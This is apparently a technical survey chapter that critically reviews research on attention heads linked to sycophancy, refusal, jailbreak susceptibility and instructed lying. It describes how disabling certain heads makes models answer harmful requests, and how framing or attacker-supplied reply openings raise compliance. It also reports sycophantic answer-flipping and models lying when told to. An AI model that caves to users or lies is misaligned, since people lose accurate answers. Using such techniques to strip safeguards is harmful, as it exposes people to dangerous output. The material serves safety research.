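A large model may compensate less than a small one. Gupta and colleagues removed heads worth about 0.8 of the logit difference from models in the Pythia family. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference ended up slightly above where it started. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.58, and by 0.88 when they held the backup heads fixed, so those heads were still making up for part of the loss. However much compensation researchers find in a small model, they should therefore repeat the test on the model they care about.

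The drop with backup heads held fixed doesn't measure how much they repair, because the removed heads also feed other components and the drop includes that indirect damage. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a direct contribution of 0.89 while holding both the backups and the copy-suppression heads in place, and the drop was 1.77.

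## Probing and steering heads: sycophancy and truthfulness

Many studies of unintended behaviour start by looking for heads whose output predicts the behaviour, rather than by removing or patching heads. They then add a vector to that output while the model runs. This method is popular because it needs no carefully matched prompts and can also serve as a fix. But it doesn't test the same thing as an ablation, and a drop in the behaviour doesn't by itself show that these heads produce it.

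### Training a probe and adding its direction

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the method at the level of heads, to make Llama models answer more truthfully. The first step is to train a linear probe on each head. If $z$ is the head's weighted average of values, before the output matrix, the probe estimates the probability of the behaviour as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

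Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The researcher then ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples and selects the best few.

The second step, steering, adds a multiple of $w$ to each selected head's output as the model writes its reply:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $w$, so $\alpha$ gives the size of the push in standard deviations. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour.

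Suppose a head's output is (2, 1), and its probe has $w$ = (0.6, −0.8) and $b$ = 0. The probe's estimate is 0.60. With $s$ = 0.5 and $\alpha$ = −4, the push adds (−1.2, 1.6), so the output becomes (0.8, 2.6) and the estimate falls to 0.17. A push along $w$ always changes the probe's estimate, so the experiment has to test whether it also changes what the model writes.

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the best head distinguished true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. They then steered a limited number of heads in Alpaca, a fine-tuned Llama model, which raised its truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. They did not claim to understand the mechanism behind the improvement.

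### Answers that flip after "are you sure?"

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) applied the method to sycophancy. In their test, the model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The flip rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on the heads, the MLP layers and the residual stream, then steered each with the directions the probes found.

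| Condition | Gemma-3-4B: flips | Llama-3.2-3B: flips |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP layers, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads gave the lowest flip rate in both models. In Llama, steering along the probe direction lowered the rate by 26.7 percentage points. Steering in a random direction lowered it by 9 points, a third as much, and the system prompt alone lowered it by about half as much. Neither control lowered the rate in Gemma.

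The result for Gemma is also much less certain than the one for Llama. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma went from flipping 35 of 86 correct first answers to flipping 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. The random direction gave 38 of 89.

The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy of the second answer, another of the study's measures. In Gemma, this rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, or 18 more correct answers. Eight of these came from the model keeping more of its correct first answers. The other 10 came from questions it had first answered wrongly, so over half of the gain wasn't resistance to the user's doubt. In Llama, the whole gain came from correct first answers that the model kept.

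Genadi and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength by trying many combinations, which inflates the best result unless they tested it on separate questions. They also applied the chosen settings to two other question sets, MMLU and ARC. In Llama, steering lowered the flip rate from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC, much smaller drops than on TruthfulQA. The system prompt did about as well on MMLU, at 58.3%. In Gemma, steering lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC.

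Heads that help a model answer truthfully may not help it stand by its answer when a user questions it. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along Li and colleagues' truthful direction, both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it flipped its answers about as often as before. About a third of the 32 heads with the best sycophancy probes were also among the 32 best for truthfulness. The two kinds of probe pointed in slightly opposed directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22.

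### Accurate probes that steer badly

In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, but steering the residual stream left the flip rate at 41.2%, no better than the original 40.7%. MLP probes reached 97.3% accuracy, but steering with them did no better. When Genadi and colleagues steered four of Llama's MLP layers at once, the accuracy of its first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several MLP layers also often made the output repetitive or incoherent.

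One possible reason is that the probes detect sycophancy after it has happened. Genadi and colleagues give an example pair of dialogues from their data in which the question, the first answer and the user's doubt are the same. In one dialogue, the model then apologises and changes its answer, and in the other it politely keeps its first answer. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so they must be identical in the two dialogues until the second reply begins. A probe can distinguish such a pair only by using activations from that reply, and the words "My apologies" may be enough. Changing the activations that represent an apology needn't change the answer that follows. Some of the steered replies still apologise for the first answer and then repeat it.

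The best direction for a probe can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose a head's output has two entries. The first is $u + n$, where $u$ is 1 in sycophantic replies and 0 in others, and $n$ is unrelated noise that varies by several units. The second is $n/3$. Subtracting three times the second entry from the first gives exactly $u$, so the direction (1, −3) is a perfect probe. But if later components use only the first entry, a push of length 1 along this direction changes that entry by just 0.32. The difference between the average outputs for sycophantic and other replies is (1, 0). A push of length 1 along that direction changes the first entry by 1, although the direction makes a much worse probe because of the noise.

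Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ corrects for that variation, as a good probe must, and a large one gives the plain difference. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, but an intermediate direction did better than either. These experiments steered the residual stream, so the percentages may not apply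 to single heads.

A probe can become more effective for steering if its training takes the rest of the model into account. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation. The median steering effect rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works better on heads because heads carry information between tokens and act as bottlenecks for sycophancy. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the head intervention could change many heads across several layers, while the residual-stream tests mainly changed one layer at a time. It also didn't control for the total size of the intervention. A fairer test would match the number of layers and how much each intervention affects the model on unrelated text.

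### What the selected heads attend to

Genadi and colleagues then compared attention in the 32 Gemma heads with the most accurate sycophancy probes and the 32 with the least accurate. They divided each dialogue into the question, the first answer, the user's doubt, the model's sycophantic expression (such as "You are absolutely right") and the second answer, and measured where the heads attended from the last two parts. The heads with accurate probes attended mostly to the later parts, including the doubt and the apology, while the others spread their attention more evenly.

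This result compares the selected heads with other heads, but doesn't show whether their attention differs when the model gives in. The user expresses doubt in every dialogue, and the selected heads may attend to it just as strongly when the model stands by its answer. Selecting heads by probe accuracy could also produce the result. If the apology is the clearest sign that the model changed its answer, a head that attends to the apology will copy information about it, and a probe on that head will be accurate. A probe on a head that attends mostly to the original question will be inaccurate. The selection would then favour heads that attend to the end of the dialogue, even if none of them influenced the second answer. Heads also tend to attend to recent tokens, and the doubt and the apology are the most recent.

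A better test would measure the same heads' attention at the last token before the second reply, and compare dialogues in which the model gives in with dialogues in which it doesn't. Gupta and Tembey made this kind of comparison for prompt injection when they separated successful attacks from failed ones. The dialogues would need different questions, matched for length and difficulty, or small changes in how the user expresses doubt. Sampling several replies to the same dialogue would not work, because the attention weights before the reply would be identical every time.

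Genadi and colleagues describe attention patterns as a diagnostic correlation, not a full account of the model's decision. But they suggest that steering works by reducing the weight on the user's disagreement. Adding a vector to a head's output can't directly change that head's attention weights, because the head has already computed them. It could change attention in later layers or at later tokens, but they report no measurement of attention during steering.

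### Patching and removing heads in sycophantic runs

Unlike the January study, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed heads. Their September paper, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user adds an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied each head's output at the last token from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

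A head could matter in this test because it carries the user's opinion or because it passes on the model's answer, whatever that answer is. To separate these roles, Chen and colleagues added a control with no user opinion, where only the letter of the correct option changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both tests, so they seem to pass on answers in general. A smaller set in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on these "opinion heads" could decode the user's wrong answer but were much worse at decoding the right one.

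Probes on the later heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give. A probe trained to detect sycophancy could therefore score well on heads that only pass on the final answer, which is a concern for any study that selects heads by probe accuracy.

Removing a small set of opinion heads from the Llama model eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement, with little loss of accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. Chen and colleagues also varied the format, and eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the opinion described the wrong answer without naming it. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion.

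But only four of the ten stayed the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative, which is the kind of pushback Genadi and colleagues studied. Some of the heads that mattered here had worked against sycophancy when the user named an answer. Probes could decode the original correct answer from several of them, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The patching supports the claim that the heads matter, but the suppression claim relies on the probes. Measuring what the heads write to the correct answer's logit would test suppression more directly.

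Researchers who report "sycophancy heads" should state what the user did to provoke the sycophancy and how much of the effect the heads explain. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares several kinds of sycophancy and finds that the ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the causal effect of the full layers. The head most specific to sycophancy stood out when the experimenters removed it, but not in their measures of attention.

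### Selecting heads by their effect on the output

If probe accuracy is a poor guide to where steering works, researchers can rank heads by another criterion. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, rank them by how a push would change the first word of the reply. They wanted models to solve maths problems correctly when told to answer directly, without written reasoning. For each head, they took the direction $\theta$ from its average output on problems the model got wrong to its average on problems it got right. A push of one standard deviation $s$ adds the vector $\delta = W_O\, s\, \theta$ to the residual stream. The head's score is

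$$\text{score} = \Delta p^\top\, W_U\, \delta$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns $\delta$ into changes in the logits. For each token, $\Delta p$ is the share of correct replies that start with it minus the share of incorrect replies that do. Suppose "To" starts 60% of correct replies and 20% of incorrect ones, while a dollar sign starts 10% and 50%. A head whose push raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and that of the dollar sign by 0.1 scores 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. A head whose push raises both by 0.5 scores zero, even if its output accurately predicts success.

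Steering the top eight heads raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K's school-level problems, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 83.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 88.0% in Gemma4-12B. Steering the eight heads with the best probes instead lowered accuracy in eight of the nine. Those tests used pushes of at least 8 standard deviations, and a weaker push might have done less harm.

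The controls are good. On harder problems (MATH-500), steering the chosen heads raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and using random directions at the chosen heads gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, steering raised accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 46.8%. Steering one head alone achieved more than half the gain from steering eight.

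Dutta and colleagues' score identifies heads that can push the model towards a good opening word, which is narrower than their subtitle, "Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models", suggests. In correct replies that word is often "To", as in "To find the total...", and the steered models typically then write out a short calculation. The best results came from heads in the last few layers, and for Llama the search selected only the final layer. The reasoning that follows may take place anywhere in the model. An obvious control would be to start each reply with "To" without steering any heads.

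Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, use a different criterion to reduce toxic output. They start from the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$\text{PNS} = P(\text{toxic if the feature is present, and not toxic if it is absent})$$

The feature here is the head's output. Measuring this probability directly would require seeing the same text with and without the feature, so the method estimates a lower bound from recorded activations. It fits a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's output and a summary of what all the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the text. A head gets a high score if its contribution to the prediction varies a lot after adjustment for those shared factors.

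This calculation does not involve changing a head and observing the result, so the score has a causal meaning only if the summary captures every shared influence that matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully identified causes inside the model and present the score as a principled way to select heads.

Their causal evidence comes from steering heads and from switching them off. With the same steering method throughout, Llama-3-8B's average toxicity score was 0.250 without steering, 0.245 with random heads, 0.204 with the heads with the most accurate probes, and 0.173 with the heads chosen by PNS. Switching off the top 36 heads by PNS, without any steering, lowered toxicity by 16.4%. Switching off the top 36 by probe accuracy lowered it by 4.3% and more than doubled perplexity. Switching off only the top 12 of these made the model slightly more toxic.

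These results suggest that PNS is the better criterion. However, removing the 36 heads cut toxic output by only 16.4%, and the reduction would have been much larger if the heads were necessary for toxic output in the ordinary sense. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared these removals only with removals of heads ranked by probes. Removing random heads as well would show how much of the reduction comes from general damage to the model. Steering the 36 heads also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 51.4% to 46.7%.

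### Why steering a head doesn't show what it normally does

If steering beats random heads and random directions, on questions that played no part in choosing the settings, it shows that the added vector influences the behaviour. Later components respond to that vector, and a developer may be able to use it. The result says much less about the head. With steering at one head $k$, the attention layer adds

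$$\sum_h W_O^h z^h \;+\; \alpha\, s\, W_O^k \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

to the residual stream. The second term would be the same if the head's normal output were zero. Later components receive only the sum, so an experimenter could delete the head, add the same vector to the stream, and still change the behaviour. The head is just the place where the experimenter adds the vector.

Another problem is that the push is so large that a head would almost never produce the resulting output by itself. Suppose a head's output along $w$ is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher when the model gives in to the user than when it doesn't. A push with $\alpha$ = −10 is more than 30 times that difference. Genadi and colleagues tested strengths up to about this size, and Dutta and colleagues settled on 15.66 for Llama and 25.53 for Qwen3-4B. The model may respond differently to such an extreme output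 than to the head's ordinary one.

If steering a head doesn't change the behaviour, that result is also hard to interpret. The head may contribute to the behaviour in a direction that the probe did not identify, or other components may compensate for the steering, as they sometimes do after an ablation.

To test whether the head normally contributes to sycophancy, a researcher can replace the push with values from the head's own outputs. One test sets the output along $w$ to its average and leaves the rest of the head's output intact. If the head does contribute, the model should flip less often. Another test takes the output along $w$ from a dialogue in which the model gave in and copies it into a matched dialogue in which it didn't. Both changes stay close to the head's normal range, but they need the same controls as any other ablation or patching experiment, including a check for compensation.

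## Judging claims about refusal heads

Refusing harmful requests is an intended behaviour, and several research groups have reported heads on which it seems to depend. Others have reported heads that work against it. These claims are hard to judge for two reasons. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic as well as in how the model responds, so a head that attends to mentions of weapons can be mistaken for a refusal head. Removing too many heads can also damage the model, which may then write nonsense that neither refuses the request nor complies with it.

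### An importance score for safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked heads by how much disabling each one changes the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request. Their score, called Ships, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with head $h$ intact, $p$, and with it disabled, $p_{-h}$:

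$$\text{Ships}(h) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{p_{-h}(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The reasoning is that safety-trained models refuse in very similar words, so a shift away from the usual probabilities is probably a shift towards answering. Computing the score takes about 6 hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours to generate full replies with each head disabled.

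Ships measures how much disabling a head changes the model's output probabilities, but not which tokens become more likely. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.05 and "Sure" with 0.05. Disabling one head moves 0.40 from "I" to "Sure", and disabling another moves 0.40 from "I" to "Sorry". Both heads score 0.42, although the model still refuses when the second is disabled.

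A high score is therefore only a reason to test a head. Zhou and colleagues did this by disabling heads and generating full replies. With the top-scoring head disabled, Llama-2-7b-chat answered about 16 times as many harmful requests, and Vicuna-7B about twice as many. Most of Llama's 1,024 heads made little difference when disabled individually. Disabling safety heads lowered scores on ordinary tasks only slightly, which is some evidence that removing them weakens refusal specifically rather than general ability.

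The result depends heavily on how a head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues either made a head attend equally to every position or shrank its output almost to zero, and the two methods identified almost entirely different heads. When they chose heads for a whole set of requests, equal attention greatly weakened refusal, while shrinking outputs had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract information about harm. Equal attention might instead weaken refusal because the head still writes a full-sized vector, an average of everything in the prompt, and this unusual vector disrupts refusal. Applying both methods and an ordinary mean ablation to the same heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

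Zhou and colleagues also copied the attention parameters of Llama-2 from before safety training into the safety-trained model, which still refused nearly as often. The heads may therefore collect information that was already useful before safety training, and other parts of the model may turn it into a refusal. "Safety head" would then describe how the model uses the head's output more than what the head computes.

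Refusal may also depend on so few heads only because of how the model was trained. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found refusal concentrated in a small share of heads in four models. When they then trained models with random heads switched off at each step, refusal became much less dependent on any small group of heads.

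When Huang and colleagues removed 200 heads from one model, 46% of its replies to harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". They interpret these replies as signs of confusion. Anyone who measured refusals by counting apologies would include them, and so could mistake damage to the model for safety.

### Heads that detect harm and heads that write refusals

A claim that "refusal heads" exist may combine two jobs, detecting harmful words and producing refusals. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, separate them. To find detection heads, they use pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and choose the heads whose attention to that word rises most when it is harmful. To find refusal heads, they compare the model's replies to the prompts in each pair. They take the average difference in the residual stream as a refusal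 direction and choose the heads that write most strongly along it.

Both definitions leave room for other explanations. A head may attend to "bomb" because the word is unexpected, as happened with the scrambled message in Santana and Vico's experiment. A better control would use pairs in which the unusual word is harmless. The refusal direction comes from replies that already contain phrases such as "I can't provide", so a head could score well by helping to continue a refusal the model has already begun. Probes for sycophancy had the same problem with apologies.

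Chu and colleagues then removed detection heads and found that the refusal heads wrote less along the refusal direction. They used random heads as a baseline, averaged over 10 draws. This supports a causal link between the two groups, but the experiment measured an internal signal, not how often the model refuses. The evidence about behaviour comes from amplifying both groups of heads and a set of MLP neurons, which raised the share of safe replies to attacks from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%. Because the heads and neurons were amplified together, the gain can't be attributed to the heads alone, and the accuracy benchmarks don't measure whether the models started refusing harmless requests.

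### Heads that suppress refusal

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the residual stream and applied it throughout this thinking. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the thinking. This looks like a decision to refuse that disappears just before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

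To find heads responsible for the drop, they gave the probe each head's output by itself:

$$s_h = w \cdot (W_O^h z^h) + b$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's weighted average of values at the point of the drop, and $w$ and $b$ come from the probe. This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of a word's, so it also misses indirect effects. A few heads, mostly in later layers, had strongly negative scores, and Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads. Removing about 3% of heads lowered the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Two of the unmodified models gave harmful replies to about 31% and 32% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

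Without the evidence from this removal, the probe results don't justify the word "refusal". The probe was trained to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, and a probe that detected only harmful topics would do equally well on these examples. The drop might then mean that information about the topic fades at the end of the thinking, whatever the model is about to do. Training the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would remove this ambiguity.

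Yin and colleagues report that removing many heads can make the model's text break down, so they removed at most 3% when generating replies and rescaled the remaining output to keep its size stable. They warn that the heads' activations may also serve other tasks, that self-repair can limit the benefit, and that standard software doesn't support such edits. They prefer fine-tuning on 700 examples chosen for the size of the drop, which lowered the harmful reply rates on JailbreakBench to 3% and 5%.

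Removing heads can damage a model so that it writes nonsense, which biases experiments in different directions depending on the result they test for. Zhou and colleagues expected removal to produce harmful replies and counted nonsense as not harmful, which hides part of a head's effect. Harmful replies became less common when they removed more than about three heads, because more replies were nonsense. Yin and colleagues expected removal to prevent harmful replies, so nonsense would exaggerate the effect. Claims that removing a head makes a model safer therefore need a separate check that the model still answers harmless requests sensibly.

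### Does misleading framing work by attracting attention?

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in misleading framing, such as a fictional scenario. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) began with the hypothesis that this framing draws attention away from the request, so the model fails to refuse it. They call this hypothesis wrapper leakage and tested it in three ways.

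The first experiment combined 200 harmful requests with several kinds of misleading framing, and with harmless framing as a control. For each model, it included only the requests that the model refused without any framing, which left 198 for Qwen2.5-7B, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 for Mistral-7B. It then compared runs in which the model refused with runs in which it complied.

Misleading framing drew attention towards itself and away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Entropy, attention to sinks and attention to nearby tokens didn't reliably separate the two groups either. The framing also caused large changes in queries, keys and values, but these were nearly identical in both groups.

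This result can be reconciled with the evidence on prompt injection, where attention differed between successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey measured 12 to 19 heads selected for their response to injections, while Gautam and colleagues looked for broad patterns across layers, an approach that could easily miss a few informative heads. Gautam and colleagues' result is good evidence against a general shift of attention as the explanation, but much weaker evidence that no head's attention predicts compliance.

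### Holding the prompt fixed

In the second experiment, Gautam and colleagues removed differences between prompts by giving Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B a single harmful request with a single framing. They sampled 100 replies from each model. Sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to refusal.

This test is stricter because the prompt is the same in every run, so it cannot help predict which runs end in refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear readout at the last token of the prompt predicted refusal with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in seven models. The prompts in that comparison differed, so detecting a dangerous topic may have been enough. With a fixed prompt, the same readout must score exactly 0.5, because the activations are identical in all 100 runs until the model samples its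 first word.

Gautam and colleagues therefore trained probes on activations at the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th tokens of the reply. In Llama and Gemma, the probes predicted the outcome well, especially from the residual stream and the MLP layers. The signal was strongest in late layers in Llama and in early to middle layers in Gemma. The probes did much worse in Mistral, but one outcome was much more common than the other there, so the result is weak evidence either way.

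When the prompt is fixed, every difference between runs must come from words already sampled in the reply. Suppose 60 replies begin with "I", of which 55 are refusals, and 40 begin with "Sure", of which 2 are. A probe at the first token of the reply could reach an AUROC of 0.92 just by recording which word came first, and no probe there could do better. This is a realistic worry, since *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that 87 of 91 refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began "I'm sorry, but I".

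The probes can predict the outcome from activations early in the reply, but this does not show that the model represents a decision separately from the reply's wording. A simple control would be to predict the outcome from the sampled words alone and check whether adding activations improves the prediction. A stricter control would be to compare runs that share their first few words.

In reasoning models, tests of refusal heads also need to account for the model's written reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured how much the harmfulness of replies varied across repeated runs of the same prompt. Fixing the written reasoning as well reduced this variation by 38% to 93% in four models. Two runs of one prompt can therefore differ mainly because the model wrote different reasoning, and a head that seems to predict refusal might only be responding to the conclusion of that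 reasoning.

Attention was no more informative in the second experiment than in the first. Its entropy over three groups of tokens (the framing, the request and everything else) didn't explain the difference between complying and refusing. But this measure is very coarse. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight on the framing, 0.3 on the request and 0.1 elsewhere has an entropy of 0.90. If the first two weights swap, the entropy is still 0.90, although the head now attends mainly to the request.

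### Removing heads whose attention doesn't predict the outcome

In the third experiment, Gautam and colleagues selected heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They screened heads by their outputs, for example by how much the length of the output changed, then kept those whose removal most reduced compliance. The model originally complied 74% of the time on the test prompts, and setting the selected heads' outputs to zero lowered this substantially. The simplest screen, based on the change in length, worked best.

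The reduction in compliance might have come from a general tendency to refuse. Gautam and colleagues checked this by removing the same heads while the model responded to harmless instructions, with and without harmless framing, and its behaviour stayed close to normal. They still describe the intervention as a coarse edit. These controls vary the prompts but not the heads, so a comparison with random sets of similar heads would strengthen the claim.

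A head can affect compliance even if its attention looks the same whether the model complies or refuses, because it may raise the probability of complying by the same amount in every run. Suppose a model complies in 50 of 100 runs of the same prompt, and chance in sampling decides which ones. One head attends to the framing with a weight of 0.6 in all 100 runs, and its output adds 2 to the logit of complying relative to refusing. Because the head's attention never varies, its AUROC for predicting compliance is 0.5. Without the head, however, the probability of complying falls from 0.50 to $1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12$, so the model complies in about 12 runs.

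A head's output can also vary while its attention stays the same. For example, a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on the previous word of the reply in every run will produce a different output after "Sure" than after "Sorry".

Gautam and colleagues tried halving the heads' outputs, amplifying them, and shifting their attention scores. These partial interventions had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads whose complete removal mattered. A threshold could explain why halving did so little. If the logit for complying is 1.0 higher than the logit for refusing, and a head adds 1.5 to that difference, then halving the head's output still leaves complying ahead by 0.25, while removing it puts refusing ahead by 0.5. A model that always picks the more likely option would switch to refusing only when the head is removed.

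A less favourable explanation is that complete removal pushes the model into an unusual state in which it refuses for other reasons. Recording the logits at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations. A steady decline would fit the threshold explanation, while a sudden jump near zero strength would suggest disruption. Without this test, the result supports the removal claim for these heads as a group, but it doesn't show that ordinary variation in their outputs controls compliance.

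### Training attention to stay consistent

Even if attention to the framing doesn't predict which runs comply, reducing its influence might lower compliance overall. Gautam and colleagues developed attention consistency training to do this. They run the model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt with misleading framing, and match up the tokens that the two share. Training then penalises differences between each head's attention weights in the two runs. For one head at one token, with weights $P$ on the plain prompt and $Q$ on the framed one, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

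$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Ships. If a head divides its attention 0.8 and 0.2 between two tokens on the plain prompt, and 0.4 and 0.6 on the framed one, the penalty is 0.086; if the weights matched, it would be zero. The training objective averages this penalty over heads, tokens and layers. It includes no correct answer, so the model learns to keep the attention it would have had without the framing.

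Gautam and colleagues trained separate model versions to resist sycophancy and jailbreaks. The sycophancy column below gives the increase in how often a model chooses a wrong answer when the user suggests it. The other columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answers, from three test sets of 100 prompts each.

| Model | Sycophancy | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
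| Gemma-3-4B | 43.6 → 0.9 points | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.7 → 0.8 points | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 0.5 points | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.2 → 0.1 points | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9 → 0.4 points | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |

The training almost eliminated this kind of sycophancy in all five models. On a different test, in which users describe their own views, the average rate of sycophantic answers fell only from 90% to 84%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The training seems to have taught the models to ignore suggested answers in multiple-choice questions more than to resist users in general.

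After training, both Gemma models complied with far fewer harmful requests on two of the three test sets. The changes in Llama were small enough to be chance. Qwen3-4B had refused almost everything before training, but its compliance then rose by about 20 percentage points on every set. It had only 65 usable training prompts, because so few jailbreaks had worked on it, but that doesn't explain why training made it worse. Averaging the five models would hide this failure, since average compliance on ClearHarm still fell from 35% to 27%.

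The improvements don't show that attention patterns caused the original failures. The training adjusts more than queries and keys, so it can change what heads write as well as where they attend. Gautam and colleagues also trained models to keep activations consistent in either the MLP layers or the residual stream, and both versions greatly reduced sycophancy. In Gemma-3-4B, all three kinds of training shifted activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities averaging about 0.75 in attention outputs and 0.79 in MLP outputs. Penalising attention differences may be one of several ways to produce much the same change in the model.

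The method provides little training signal when an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the attack doesn't change attention over the prompt, and the penalty is zero from the start. After training with this method, such openings still raised compliance by 46 percentage points in Llama, compared with 52 before, and by 36 points in Gemma-3-27B, the same as before. Training on the model's output removed the effect in both models.

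Attention consistency training also failed on long conversations. Gemma-3-27B tends to produce increasingly distressed text when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The training raised the share of replies showing high distress after 20 rejections in ordinary chats from 62.4% to 84.8%. Gautam and colleagues point out that the plain version of such a conversation is just the opening question, so most of the later text has no counterpart whose attention the model could match. Attention consistency training also lowered the model's refusal rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 39%. Training the model to produce calm replies instead reduced high distress to zero and raised the refusal rate to 87%.

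## Judging claims about heads for lying, unsupported answers and planted triggers

Researchers have also linked heads to lying, to answers that the supplied text doesn't support, and to triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. Four questions from the earlier checklist of controls help most in judging these claims: how the researchers chose the heads, whether randomly chosen heads had a smaller effect, whether the result held on new prompts, and what else changed in the model's behaviour.

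### Lying on instruction

A false answer is a lie only if the model could have given the true one. The simplest way to ensure this is to tell a model to lie about something it knows. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) did this with Llama-2-70B-chat and easy true-or-false statements. The model judged 96% of scientific statements correctly when the system prompt instructed it to be honest, and fewer than 5% when instructed to lie. A model that didn't know the answers would score about 50%, so Llama must have had the right answers available and reversed them.

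Campbell and colleagues copied the output of every head in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run on the same statement, and accuracy rose to 63%. They then repeated the copying with one of these 320 heads left out each time, using 50 statements and one pair of prompts, and accuracy fell for 46 of the heads. Copying only those 46 raised accuracy on the full set of scientific statements to 83%, more than copying all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads make honest answers less likely.

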